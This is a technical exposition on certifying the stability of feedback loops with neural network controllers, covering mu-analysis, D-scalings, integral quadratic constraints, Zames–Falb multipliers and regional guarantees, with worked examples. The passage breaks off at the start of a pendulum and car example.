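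Beyond that, the upper bound can exceed μ, and for a long time nobody knew by how much. Megretski (1993), in *On the gap between structured singular values and their upper bounds*, showed that the gap grows at most linearly with the number of blocks. In numerical experiments the ratio of the bound to μ never became large, and researchers conjectured that it always stays below some fixed constant, perhaps 2. Treil disproved this using an integral operator on a closed curve in the complex plane. The operator's μ is 1 for every smooth curve, but its best D-scaled bound grows with the length of curve packed into a disc of given radius. A curve that doubles back often enough therefore makes the ratio arbitrarily large, and cutting the curve into short pieces turns the operator into an ordinary matrix.

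The construction does not show how fast the ratio grows. Treil suspected that it grows only logarithmically with the number of blocks, which would explain why it stayed small in experiments. But a network contributes one block per neuron, so hundreds of blocks are common, and no fixed percentage limits the bound's error for every number of blocks.

### When the gain moves

So far each δ has belonged to an LTI block. A neuron does not fit that description, because its gain changes whenever its input changes. The following equation shows how much can go wrong:

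x″ + 0.1x′ + (1 + d)x = 0

It describes a lightly damped mass on a spring, where d alters the spring's stiffness. The mass comes to rest for every constant d above −1. But if d varies as d(t) = 0.3 cos 2t, completing two cycles per oscillation of the mass, the spring can be stiffer when it pulls the mass back toward the centre and softer when it slows the mass as it moves away. The oscillation then grows by about 17 per cent per cycle. For variation at this frequency, the damping prevents growth only up to an amplitude of about 0.2.

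The gain of tanh depends only on the size of its input, so it also rises and falls twice per oscillation, but the input fixes the timing. If d in the equation depends only on the position x and stays above −1, the damping removes energy and the mass comes to rest. A fixed function is therefore more restricted than a gain that can vary arbitrarily over time, and checking constant gains might seem to be enough for it.

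Mark Aizerman conjectured this in 1949: if a loop is stable for every constant gain in a range, it should be stable for every function whose output-to-input ratio stays in that range. In 1957 Rudolf Kalman proposed a more cautious version, which also requires the slope of the function to stay in the range. Both conjectures are false, and in discrete time two states are enough for a counterexample:

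y(k+1) = −0.9·y(k−1) − f(y(k))

Let f have slope 0.92 for positive inputs, slope 0.5 between −0.2 and 0, and slope 1.2 below −0.2. Replacing f with any constant gain between 0.5 and 1.2 gives a stable loop, because both eigenvalues have magnitude 0.95. With f itself, a loop that starts from −0.8 and 1 repeats the cycle −0.8, 1, −0.2 forever. For instance, f(−0.2) = −0.1, so the value after 1 and −0.2 is −0.9(1) − f(−0.2) = −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8.

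These examples show why it matters whether an engineer declares δ real or complex in the software. A neuron's gain is a real number, but the test with real δs covers only constant gains, not moving or nonlinear ones. With real δs, the spring with |d| up to 0.3 has μ = 0.3, because d must reach −1 to destabilise it. The loop with f has μ = 0.33, because its gain, 0.85 + 0.35δ, must rise to 1.9. Both pass comfortably. With complex δs, the peaks are about 3.0 and 3.9, and both loops fail the test. Unlike complex μ, real μ can also jump when M changes slightly.

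Complex μ is the safe choice here because each loop has only one block. With one block, μ equals |M|, so a peak below 1 is the condition of the small-gain theorem. That theorem allows the block to be nonlinear and time-varying, so the result for the one-neuron loop is a proof for tanh at every g below 1.9.

### Constant and frequency-dependent scalings

With two or more blocks, even complex μ can be misleading. Take two gains, δ1 and δ2, in a ring with two filters. The summing filter outputs 0.6 times the sum of two successive values, delayed by one step. The differencing filter outputs 0.6 times the difference between the current value and the previous one. Each filter has a peak gain of 1.2, the summing filter for a constant signal and the differencing filter for one that alternates in sign, and each blocks the signal that the other amplifies most. The product of the two filters' gains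 does not exceed 0.72 at any frequency, so μ peaks at √0.72, or 0.85, and the loop passes the test. D-scaling gives the same value if the engineer chooses the scaling separately at each frequency.

Now let δ1 and δ2 both switch between 1 and −1 at every step. The summing filter amplifies a constant signal by a factor of 1.2, and δ1 turns the result into an alternating signal. The differencing filter amplifies that signal by the same factor, and δ2 turns it back into a constant one. Every trip around the ring multiplies the signal by about 1.44, so it grows without limit although neither δ exceeds 1 in size.

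An LTI block of size at most 1 cannot raise the power of a signal at any frequency, but a time-varying block of the same size can take in power at one frequency and return it at another, as long as the total does not rise. *Robust Stability Under Mixed Time Varying, Time Invariant and Parametric Uncertainty* (Paganini, 1995) bases its analysis on this difference. Nonlinear functions also move power between frequencies. If a sine wave enters tanh, for example, the output contains a component at three times its frequency. Scalings that vary with frequency weight power differently at different frequencies, so a block that moves power can appear to amplify a signal when it does not. To cover such a block, the engineer must use one D for all frequencies. In the ring of two filters, the best constant D gives a bound of 1.2, so the loop correctly fails the test.

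Why a constant scaling covers a moving gain is easiest to see in the one-neuron loop. For g = 1 the loop is x(k+1) = 0.4·x(k) − 0.5·p(k), where p is never larger in size than x. Whatever the values of x and p, as long as they are not both zero,

x(k+1)² + 0.5·x(k)² < x(k)² + 0.5·p(k)²

Since p² ≤ x², we have x(k+1)² < x(k)². This argument covers a single step and does not depend on earlier or later values of δ. The factor 0.5 is the scaling, and it plays the same role as the factor on the sector inequality in the Lyapunov argument for tanh.

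Frequency-dependent scalings also lead to a Lyapunov function, but a weaker one. The function that Seiler constructs depends on the uncertain quantities, so each constant Δ has its own function. If Δ varies over time, the function changes with it, and its value at the current state may increase.

A constant scaling that satisfies the small-gain condition guarantees stability for all structured time-varying blocks. Shamma (1994), in *Robust stability with time-varying structured uncertainty*, proved that such a scaling must exist if the loop is stable for all of them. Paganini reports that Megretski found the same result independently. The result holds for any number of blocks, unlike the equality between μ and its bound for LTI blocks. According to Treil, the D-scaled bound is also exact for nonlinear blocks, whether or not they vary over time. W.-M. Lu likewise describes Q-stability, an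 LMI-based condition, as necessary and sufficient for norm-bounded blocks that are time-varying or nonlinear. The test for these larger classes of uncertainty is therefore convex, while using the knowledge that a block is LTI requires solving an NP-hard problem.

"Exact" refers to the whole class of blocks, however, so a loop that fails may still be stable with tanh.

Some blocks change slowly, which places them between blocks that never change and blocks that change arbitrarily fast. Poolla and Tikku (1995) showed that frequency-dependent scalings are necessary and sufficient for linear blocks that vary arbitrarily slowly. To measure the rate of variation, they compare delaying a signal before it enters the block with delaying it afterwards. The difference is 0 for an LTI block and 2, the largest possible value, for the δs that switch sign at every step. They also bound the fastest variation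 that a loop can tolerate. Meinsma, Iwasaki and Fu (2000), in *When Is (D,G)-Scaling Both Necessary and Sufficient*, found that the (D,G)-scaling bound for partly real blocks is exact for certain linear time-varying blocks.

When a controller learns with a small learning rate, its weights drift slowly. By Poolla and Tikku's result, frequency-dependent scalings may cover that drift if it stays within the tolerated rate. These scalings do not cover the activations, whose gains change as quickly as the signals in the loop.

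A realistic Delta often contains both kinds of block, such as neurons together with an LTI block for unmodelled plant dynamics. Using constant scalings for all of them would give a valid but unnecessarily conservative test. Paganini keeps the scalings constant for the time-varying blocks and lets the others vary with frequency, which still gives a convex test. He also derives an exact test in terms of μ, but it involves several frequencies at once, one for each independent scaling of the time-varying part. With one scalar block per neuron, a network of 100 neurons would require a joint search over 100 frequencies.

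### Kretchmar's test and current software

Kretchmar knew about this problem. His stability theorems require a version of the μ test that allows non-LTI blocks, but the Matlab toolbox he used implemented only the version with frequency-dependent scalings. He acknowledges that his application of the theorems is therefore flawed and that the toolbox gives no formal guarantee for his networks. He adds that one can construct unstable loops that pass the toolbox's test, as the ring of two filters does. He kept the test because researchers knew it well and because, in his experience, it was "a very good indicator" of stability for his systems. For a formal guarantee he relied on the IQC test, which his first task also passed.

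His evidence for the indicator is experience with a handful of loops, which cannot rule out the failure he describes. There is a stronger argument for a network like the one in his first task, which has one input, the tracking error, and one output. Every entry of M(ω) is then the product of an input weight, an output weight and a frequency response that all entries share. The best D depends only on the ratios of the weights, so it is the same at every frequency. A peak below 1 for complex δs is therefore a constant-scaling certificate, and it covers tanh. This argument does not extend to his distillation column, which has several inputs and outputs.

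Kretchmar thought it likely that a stronger test would enter the Matlab toolbox. According to the MathWorks documentation, the current function, mussv, still returns an upper and a lower bound at each frequency when given a frequency response. But an engineer can use such a function for the stronger test by replacing the frequency sweep with a single constant matrix that maps the current state and the signals p to the next state and the signals z. For the one-neuron loop with g = 1, the rows of this matrix are (0.4, −0.5) and (1, 0). The one-step delay becomes an extra block in Delta, a complex scalar repeated once for every state. With only one matrix there is only one D, and if the scaled upper bound is below 1, the result covers time-varying and nonlinear blocks.

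Kretchmar lists this bound among the valid ones but writes that no available software implements it. *Mu Analysis and Synthesis Toolbox* (2005), the manual of the older Matlab toolbox, documents a command that accepts a constant matrix and returns the bounds and the scalings behind them, so software could compute the bound by 2005 at the latest. The engineer has to declare the neurons' δs complex, for the reason the spring and the loop with f illustrate. The engineer can also pass the inequality M*XM − X < 0 directly to a general LMI solver. The part of X that belongs to the states then serves as the matrix P of a quadratic Lyapunov function, so the result can be checked without repeating the search.

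## The integral quadratic constraint test

Mu-analysis describes a block by its size, its place in Delta and whether it may change over time. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) can express further facts about a block, for instance that tanh is the same increasing function at every step. Megretski and Rantzer set out the theorem behind the test in a technical report, *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (1995), two years before the journal version.

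Call the block's input z and its output p, and let ẑ(ω) and p̂(ω) be their components at frequency ω. The block satisfies the IQC defined by Π if

∫ (ẑ(ω), p̂(ω))* Π(ω) (ẑ(ω), p̂(ω)) dω ≥ 0

for every input z of finite energy. The matrix Π is the multiplier, and it may be different at each frequency. With rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), the inequality states that the output never has more energy than the input. With rows (0, 1) and (1, −2), it is the sector bound 2p(z − p) ≥ 0, summed over time. Energy is the same whether one adds it up over time or over frequency (Parseval's theorem), so a constant Π always gives a plain sum over time.

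### The theorem and its premises

The theorem concerns the loop

z = M·p + f
p = Δ(z) + e

where f and e are outside disturbances, M is a stable LTI block and Δ has finite gain. It has three premises:

1. For every τ from 0 to 1, the loop with τΔ in place of Δ is well-posed: any disturbances produce exactly one response, and that response does not depend on their future values.
2. For every τ from 0 to 1, τΔ satisfies the IQC defined by Π.
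3. For some ε > 0, (M(ω), I)* Π(ω) (M(ω), I) ≤ −εI at every frequency.

The loop is then stable, meaning that up to any time T, the energy of z and p is at most a fixed multiple of the energy of f and e.

The first premise is usually easy to meet. If the plant reacts one step after the control signal and the network has ordinary layers, the equations have a unique solution for every τ. The second is also easy to meet for a sector from 0 to 1, because scaling tanh down only lowers its gain. Megretski and Rantzer point out that the scaled-down versions need no separate check whenever the upper left block of Π is positive semidefinite and the lower right block is negative semidefinite.

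A local sector constraint can fail when the block is scaled down. If the gain of tanh lies between 0.76 and 1, half of tanh has a gain below 0.76 and violates the constraint. The engineer therefore first moves the fixed gain 0.88 into M, which leaves a block with a gain between −0.12 and 0.12. Scaling this block down keeps its gain in that range. M must be stable after the move.

### Why the conclusion follows

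The second and third premises pull in opposite directions. Any input and output of τΔ make the quadratic expression non-negative, and any input and output of M make it negative. No nonzero signal of finite energy can therefore satisfy both blocks at once. Because the third premise holds with a margin ε, Megretski and Rantzer get a stronger statement from this: there is a constant c, the same for all τ, such that

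size of z ≤ c × size of (z − τMΔ(z))

The expression in brackets is the disturbance needed to produce z. But this only covers signals known to have finite energy, and in an unstable loop the signals may grow forever.

The proof therefore starts at τ = 0, where Δ is disconnected and the loop is stable because M is. If the loop is stable for some τ, it is also stable for slightly larger values, because the small change in τΔ acts like a block of small gain. Each step can increase τ by any amount below 1/(c × gain of M × gain of Δ). This bound is the same at every τ because c does not depend on τ, so finitely many steps reach τ = 1.

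A loop that violates only the second premise shows why the path is necessary:

x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + p(k), with p(k) = x(k)

The state grows by a factor of 1.9 per step, yet the block satisfies 0.5x² − (p − x)² ≥ 0 and M strictly satisfies the matching frequency inequality. The constraint permits gains between about 0.29 and 1.71, all of which make the loop unstable. The frequency inequality shows that no gain in this range puts the loop on the border of instability, but not which side of the border the loop is on. The path from τ = 0 is needed to determine the side, and it can't be used here because the block's output at τ = 0, p = 0, violates the constraint.

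### From frequencies to a matrix inequality

The third premise is a separate inequality at each of infinitely many frequencies. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov (KYP) lemma replaces them with a single LMI. Write M with its state x:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·p(k)
z(k) = C·x(k) + N·p(k)

For a network controller, N holds the weights that lead from one hidden layer to the next. If Π is constant and A is stable, the third premise holds if and only if there is a symmetric matrix P such that

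(Ax + Bp)ᵀP(Ax + Bp) − xᵀPx + (z, p)ᵀΠ(z, p) < 0

for all x and p that are not both zero. One direction is easy to see. When M carries a pure oscillation, its state changes phase from one step to the next but not size, so the two terms with P cancel and leave the frequency inequality. The other direction, that a suitable P always exists, is the substance of the lemma.

For n neurons in the sector from 0 to 1, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, use the multiplier with rows (0, Λ) and (Λ, −2Λ), where Λ is diagonal and holds one non-negative weight λ per neuron. Putting this into the inequality gives a matrix that must be negative definite. Its two block rows are

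AᵀPA − P,  AᵀPB + CᵀΛ
BᵀPA + ΛC,  BᵀPB + ΛN + NᵀΛ − 2Λ

The unknowns are P and Λ. Both enter linearly, so this is an LMI, with one row for every state and every neuron.

In the one-neuron loop x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − v·tanh(w·x(k)), let p be the neuron's output divided by its input weight, so p = tanh(w·x)/w. Then p/x lies between 0 and 1, the loop becomes x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − g·p(k) with g = vw, and the matrix is

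−0.19P,  λ − 0.9gP
λ − 0.9gP,  g²P − 2λ

With P = 1 and λ = g, the diagonal entries are −0.19 and g² − 2g, and the determinant is 0.2g(1.9 − g), so the matrix is negative definite for every g between 0 and 1.9. No other choice of P and λ can extend this range, because the loop loses stability at g = 1.9.

The frequency inequality gives the same limit. It requires the real part of M(ω) = −g/(e^(jω) − 0.9) to stay below 1, and that real part is largest at the highest frequency, where it equals g/1.9. This condition is the circle criterion, which engineers checked on a plot of M(ω) long before LMI solvers existed.

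### One test for several blocks

If Δ satisfies several IQCs, it also satisfies any sum of them with non-negative weights, and the solver can search for the weights together with P. To combine different blocks, the engineer stacks their inputs into z and their outputs into p, writes a constraint for each block, and adds the constraints in the same way. Rantzer's *Scalable Robustness Analysis Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* reduces the computation to checking whether some weighted sum of given symmetric matrices is definite.

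A Delta with a network, unmodelled dynamics and a delay could use these three constraints:

activation: p(z − p) ≥ 0
LTI dynamics of gain at most 1: |ẑ|² − |p̂|² ≥ 0
delay of at most θ: ρ(ω)²·|ẑ|² − |p̂|² ≥ 0

In the third line, p is the delayed signal minus the original, and ρ(ω) is the largest possible ratio of that difference's magnitude to the signal's at frequency ω. It equals 2 sin(θω/2) up to ω = π/θ and 2 beyond. ρ is close to zero at low frequencies because a short delay hardly changes a slow signal. The weights on the second and third lines may vary with frequency, but the weight on an activation must be constant, for the same reason that frequency-dependent scalings are unsafe for neurons.

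Megretski and Rantzer demonstrate the method on a third-order plant with a saturating actuator and delayed feedback. The small-gain theorem treats saturation and delay together as a block of gain 1 and certifies controller gains up to 1.37, however short the delay is. Using separate constraints for saturation and delay, they obtain a curve of certified gain against maximum delay. Rantzer treats a servo with friction and a delay in a similar way. Simulations were stable at every point on a grid of parameter values, and the IQC test also covers the values between those points.

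Combined constraints can still be conservative. Take the one-neuron loop with g = 1, and suppose that the actuator delivers p + q instead of p, where q is the output of an unknown LTI block of gain at most b driven by p:

x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) − p(k) − q(k)

The two constraints are 2p(x − p) ≥ 0 and b²p² − q² ≥ 0, the second summed over time. With V = 0.9x² and weights of 1 and 4.75, the LMI holds for b = 0.43. This is very nearly the largest b that this pair of constraints can certify, even if the second weight varies with frequency. The loop tolerates more than twice as much error, as a better multiplier will show.

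### Constraints over every finite horizon

When P is positive definite, the LMI also gives a proof in the time domain. Let s(k) be the weighted sum of the constraints at step k. The LMI implies

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + s(k) ≤ −ε|x(k)|²

Adding this up from step 0 to step T gives

V(x(T+1)) + Σ s(k) + ε Σ |x(k)|² ≤ V(x(0))

If Σ s(k) is non-negative, one can drop it along with the first term. The energy of the state is then bounded, and the state must approach zero. Because T is arbitrary, the sum has to be non-negative for every T. Constraints that guarantee this are called hard, while soft constraints guarantee a non-negative sum only over all time.

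A sector bound is hard because each term in its sum is non-negative. A one-step delay satisfies a constraint that is only soft. Its output p has the same total energy as its input z, so the sum of p² − z² over all time is zero, which meets the requirement that it be non-negative. Up to step T, however, the last input has not yet come out, and the sum is −z(T)². A stability proof cannot simply use the sum over all time, because that sum makes sense only if the signals have finite energy, which is what the proof is supposed to establish.

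The original theorem needs only soft constraints, because its proof increases τ instead of integrating over time. Seiler, Packard and Balas, in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, find it interesting that constraints over an infinite horizon can establish a bound on every finite horizon. Proofs about neural networks often need constraints that hold over finite horizons, because with local sector bounds the proof must follow the loop step by step to show that the neuron inputs stay within the chosen range. The same problem arises in *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018), which bounds the states a system can reach in a given time and notes that soft constraints cannot be used directly in such an analysis.

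Many soft constraints are also hard, or can be made so. A soft constraint is hard if Π is constant and its lower right part is negative semidefinite. If the sum were negative at some time T, we could switch the input off after T. Only the output would then contribute, and its contribution is zero or negative, so the sum over all time would be negative, which contradicts the soft constraint. *Scaled Graph Containment for Feedback Stability* (2026) proves that soft and hard constraints are equivalent for constant multipliers with a positive upper left and a negative lower right part.

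A multiplier that varies with frequency requires a filter with memory. The engineer splits Π into a stable filter and a constant matrix, feeds z and p through the filter, and adds the filter's states to x. The LMI then has the same form as before but is larger. The same Π has many possible splits, and according to *Conditions for the equivalence between IQC and graph separation stability results* (2017), some may give a hard constraint and others only a soft one. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015) states that a hard split exists whenever the upper left part of Π is positive and the lower right part negative at all frequencies, and includes an algorithm for computing it. Requiring a hard split can make the result more conservative, as it does in an example from the reachability paper.

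The time-domain proof also needs P to be positive definite, which the KYP lemma does not guarantee for every multiplier. For the unstable loop with p = x, the LMI has the solution P = −1. The function V = −x² decreases at every step, but only because the state grows without bound. But with a sector from 0 to 1 and a stable A, the upper left block of the LMI forces P to be positive definite. *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* gives a time-domain proof for the harder case of frequency-dependent multipliers.

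### The circle criterion and Zames–Falb multipliers

The multiplier with a diagonal Λ is the weakest of the common families for activation functions. A solver can instead search over full matrices Π that satisfy the constraint for every combination of gains in the sector. To guarantee this, the engineer has to check every corner of the sector, where each gain is at its lowest or highest value. For gains that vary arbitrarily over time, Megretski and Rantzer proved that this search succeeds exactly when a single quadratic Lyapunov function works at every corner. A network with 64 neurons has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ corners, so the diagonal version is the practical one for most networks.

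No static sector multiplier, full or diagonal, uses the fact that a neuron applies the same function at every step. Zames–Falb multipliers do. In the loop with the imperfect actuator, let r = x − p be the part of the input that the neuron does not pass on. Since tanh has a slope between 0 and 1, both p and r increase with x. Multiplying each p(k) by the r of the same step pairs large values with large values, and by the rearrangement inequality no shifted pairing gives a larger sum. Therefore

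Σ p(k)·(r(k) − 0.9·r(k−1)) ≥ 0

The factor 0.9 matches the plant. With a disturbance d added to the right-hand side of the loop equation, and starting from rest, the loop gives

r(k) − 0.9·r(k−1) = −p(k) − 0.1·p(k−1) − q(k−1) + d(k−1)

Putting this into the sum and bounding each product by the sizes of its two signals leads to

size of p ≤ size of d / (0.9 − b)

The loop is stable for every b below 0.9, whereas the sector bound reached only 0.43. The new limit is exact, because at q = 0.9p the loop near zero is x(k+1) = 0.9x − 1.9x = −x, which no longer settles. The sector bound is lower because it must also cover neurons that, unlike tanh, have a gain that jumps from one step to the next.

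The general form subtracts a weighted sum of many shifted values of r, with non-negative weights that sum to at most 1. If the function is odd, the weights may have either sign, as long as their absolute values sum to at most 1. The shifts can also be forward in time, in which case the multiplier is called acausal. Such a constraint does not require knowledge of the future, because comparing p with a later r is the same as comparing r with an earlier p, so a filter that stores past values of both signals is enough.

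For Megretski and Rantzer's plant, in a loop without delay, the extra freedom widens the range of controller gains that can be certified. The circle criterion certifies gains below 8.12. The Popov criterion, which adds a constraint involving the rate of change of the input, raises that limit to 8.90. A single Zames–Falb multiplier proves the loop stable for every positive gain.

### Measured gains for tanh networks

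Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues applied acausal Zames–Falb multipliers to network controllers in *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* (2021) and proved that the constraints hold over every finite horizon. This let them combine the constraints with local bounds and compute an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop returns to equilibrium. The solver minimises the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, and a smaller trace generally means a larger ellipsoid.

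The larger example is a vehicle-steering controller from Yin and colleagues, with two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons. The loop also contains a saturating actuator and an LTI uncertainty of gain up to 0.1, so a single LMI covers the neurons, the saturation and the uncertainty. All shifts were limited to one step.

| Multipliers | Trace | Largest feasible input range | Unknowns | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
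| Circle criterion, diagonal | 3.842 | 0.67 | 98 | 0.88 s |
| Zames–Falb, past values only | 2.726 | 1.47 | 2,754 | 124 s |
| Zames–Falb, acausal | 2.696 | 1.51 | 9,442 | 2,095 s |

The input range is the largest bound on the first-layer inputs for which the LMI stays feasible. Past values alone lower the trace by 29 per cent, which would make each axis of the ellipsoid about 19 per cent longer if all the axes grew in proportion. Adding future values lowers the trace by another 1 per cent and takes 17 times as long, around 35 minutes on a laptop. Most of the extra unknowns come from the filter rather than the multipliers. The filter stores one past input and one past output for each of the 64 neurons, which adds 128 states, and the block of the Lyapunov matrix for these states alone has 8,256 independent entries.

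Yin and colleagues had already used the multipliers in the second row and reported a trace of 2.9. The improvement to 2.726 came from a better search over the input range. In this example, the acausal multipliers add only the small final improvement.

Zames–Falb multipliers help more if the neurons share one function. For a pendulum with a bias-free network of two layers of five tanh neurons each, Pauli and colleagues found hardly any benefit from multipliers that treat every neuron separately. Multipliers that also compare different neurons, at the same step and at neighbouring steps, gave clearly larger regions of attraction. Biases generally rule out both the multipliers that compare neurons and the static constraints that link them.

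### Dynamic multipliers for repeated ReLU

Many of the static constraints for ReLU are products of quantities that are never negative, such as the output p and the difference p − z. These products remain non-negative when the two quantities come from different time steps. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to build a family of dynamic multipliers. A filter stores the last N inputs and outputs of all neurons, and the solver chooses a weight for every permitted product. The weighted sums of these products are non-negative over every finite horizon. The family includes the Zames–Falb multipliers for repeated functions with slope between 0 and 1, so its bounds for ReLU cannot be worse than those from Zames–Falb multipliers alone. Increasing N cannot make the bounds worse either, because the solver can set the new weights to zero.

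Their example is a recurrent network with two ReLU neurons. The test returns an upper bound on the energy gain from the disturbance to the output:

| Multipliers | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope between 0 and 1 (Zames–Falb) | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Repeated ReLU | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding one step of memory. After that, the slope-based bound levels off, while the ReLU bound keeps falling. The true gain is at least 1, because a positive pulse on the first disturbance input passes through the first ReLU to the output unchanged. At N = 3, the ReLU bound is therefore at most 14 per cent too high, while the static slope bound in the first column is more than twelve times the true value.

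Vahedi Noori and colleagues also tried a method without a filter, which treats several consecutive steps as one step of a larger system and applies the static ReLU constraints to that system. Its best bound was 2.357. The average solver time for the new multipliers rose from 0.46 seconds at N = 0 to 1.34 seconds at N = 3. These times are a poor guide to practical controllers. Each stored step adds an input and an output per neuron to the state, and the weights link every neuron with every other, so solving for 64 neurons would take far longer. The constraints also apply to ReLU measured from zero, and the example has no biases.

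### D-scaled mu bounds as a special case

Choose Π with rows (X, 0) and (0, −X), where X is positive and has the structure that the blocks permit. The third premise becomes

M*XM − X < 0

at every frequency. This is Packard and Doyle's condition for the D-scaled upper bound on mu to be below 1, and the same rules determine when X may vary with frequency. A constant but unknown real gain permits a further off-diagonal term in Π, which corresponds to the G-scaling. Megretski and Rantzer describe these IQCs as the basis of the standard upper bounds on mu. Only the bounds fit into the framework, not the exact value of mu.

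For a neuron in the sector from 0 to 1, the two tests coincide. Writing p = (0.5 + 0.5δ)z gives δz = 2p − z, and

z² − (δz)² = 4p(z − p)

The left-hand side is the size bound on δ, which D-scaling weights, and the right-hand side is the sector inequality, which Λ weights. So a mu bound with constant scalings certifies the same networks as an IQC test with a diagonal sector multiplier.

The comparison also shows where Kretchmar's mu test is flawed. The test uses frequency-dependent scalings, which amount to a constraint that tanh may violate because it moves energy between frequencies. An IQC analysis makes this assumption explicit, since the engineer has to justify a multiplier for each block before using it. Zames–Falb multipliers certify more than any scaling that is valid for tanh, as the rise from 0.43 to 0.9 in the actuator example illustrates.

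### What the solver returns

The basic test checks whether the LMI is feasible. If it is, the solver returns P and the weights as a certificate. Infeasibility does not prove the loop unstable. Unlike a mu sweep, the basic test does not give a robustness margin.

The first way to get a number from the test is to minimise a gain. If e now denotes an output of interest and d a disturbance, adding |e|² − γ²|d|² to the left-hand side of the inequality turns the stability test into a proof that the gain from d to e is at most γ. Since γ² enters linearly, the solver can minimise it in a single run. The bounds for the two-neuron ReLU network came from this minimisation. Rantzer's servo example, which has 62 unknowns, gives a gain of 4.71. Junnarkar and colleagues replace the added term with other quadratic expressions to certify further properties, such as passivity, which roughly means that the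 loop cannot generate energy.

The other way is to enlarge a bound until the test fails. The bound usually multiplies an unknown weight, as b² does in the actuator example, so the problem is not an LMI when both are unknown. It is an LMI for any fixed value of the bound, so bisection finds the limit in a handful of runs. Pauli and colleagues bisected on the range of the first-layer inputs. The same approach works for a decay rate. *Performance Guarantees in Learning and Robust Control* (Boczar, 2019) extends the IQC test to certify a specific exponential rate at which the state shrinks.

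The certified gain and the margin found by bisection can behave very differently. In the one-neuron loop with g = 1, the smallest certifiable gain from a disturbance to the state is 10 with or without the network, because a large disturbance saturates tanh and makes the network's correction negligible. Bisection on the actuator error b gives a margin of 0.43 with the sector multiplier and 0.9 with the Zames–Falb multiplier for the same loop.

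## What a passed test guarantees

A passed test guarantees that, in the model, the loop made of M and Delta is stable for every Delta that satisfies the assumed bounds. Depending on the certificate, "stable" means either that the state returns to the equilibrium or that disturbances of finite energy produce signals of finite energy. This guarantee does not depend on how the weights were trained.

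The conclusion depends on several premises, and for each of them there is a simple loop that goes wrong without it.

| Premise | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The real plant is M with one of the allowed Deltas | The one-neuron loop passes with g = 1.8, but a plant that reacts 6 per cent more strongly to the control signal makes it unstable |
| Every block satisfies its bound for all the signals it receives | The loop x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) − 0.5·tanh(x(k)) has a proof for states between −1 and 1, but a state that starts at 6 grows without limit |
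| The test allows blocks that vary as fast as the real ones | The ring of two filters passes with frequency-dependent scalings, but gains that switch sign at every step make its signals grow |
| The proof starts from a stable loop | The block p = x meets the frequency inequality, but the state grows by a factor of 1.9 per step |
| All allowed loops have the equilibrium that the bounds assume | The loop settles somewhere else, or nowhere |
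| The weights stay as tested | Switching between two stable settings makes the state grow |
| The solver's matrices really satisfy the inequality | The loop x(k+1) = x(k) satisfies it with "≤ 0" in place of "< 0", but never converges |

### Global and regional guarantees

If the bounds hold for every input, as the sector from 0 to 1 does for tanh, the guarantee is global, meaning that the loop recovers from any starting state. Bounds that hold only over a limited range of inputs give a regional guarantee, which covers only some starting states.

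Often a local guarantee is the best possible. A tanh network has a bounded output, and real actuators saturate in any case. If the plant diverges exponentially from the equilibrium without control, there are states from which no bounded control signal can bring it back. In the table's loop with the factor 1.1, these are the states beyond 5.

A regional proof must also show that the state stays where the bounds hold. Suppose they hold on the square where p and q both lie between −1 and 1, and the loop sends the state (p, q) to (2q, 0). This loop is stable, but it takes (0, 1) to (2, 0), outside the square, where the network may violate the bounds. The engineer therefore cannot certify the whole square. However, the function V = p² + 5q² falls at every step, so a state that starts with V ≤ 1 stays within that limit. These states form an ellipse inside the square that extends to 1 in the p direction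 but only to 0.45 in the q direction.

### An ellipsoid inside a box

Yin and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for an LTI plant with a network controller. For each first-layer neuron i, the engineer chooses the largest allowed deviation rᵢ of its input from the resting value. These limits define a box of states, and interval bound propagation turns them into sector bounds for all the neurons. With V(x) = (x − x\*)ᵀP(x − x\*), where x\* is the equilibrium, the solver then looks for a positive definite P and non-negative factors λᵢ that meet two conditions:

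V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + (sector terms weighted by λᵢ) < 0
WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ rᵢ²

The first condition must hold for all nonzero deviations of the state and the neuron outputs from equilibrium. In the second, Wᵢ is the row of first-layer weights for neuron i. The left-hand side is the largest squared deviation that a state with V ≤ 1 can cause at that neuron, so the condition keeps the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 inside the box.

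The bounds that make V fall hold only while the state is in the box, so the proof shows by induction that the state stays there. If the state is in the ellipsoid at step k, the bounds hold, so V falls and the state is still in the ellipsoid at step k + 1. Every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid therefore stays in it and converges to the equilibrium.

For the one-state loop with the factor 1.1, the second condition allows the interval from −r to r, and the first is feasible as long as tanh(r)/r exceeds 0.2, which holds for every r up to just below 5. The certified interval in this loop can therefore come arbitrarily close to the true region of attraction. In general the best r is not obvious, and Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values and minimising the trace of P for each.

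Their second theorem adds uncertainty in the plant, which the engineer describes with hard IQCs. The filters in these constraints have their own states, so the ellipsoid is now in the combined space of plant and filter states. The certified starting states are the slice of this ellipsoid where all filter states are zero. V need not fall at every step, since the constraints only guarantee that a sum counted from the start is non-negative, but it never exceeds its initial value.

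This theorem has two more premises. The equilibrium must be at zero for every allowed perturbation, which excludes perturbations that push on a loop at rest. The perturbation must also start with no stored energy. If a flexible part of the machine is already vibrating when the controller takes over, the certificate does not apply, even if the plant state is well inside the certified set.

### A pendulum and a car

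Yin and colleagues applied the second theorem to two controllers, each with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. They trained both with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that explores by adding random variation to the control signal. The certificates apply to the controllers without this variation.

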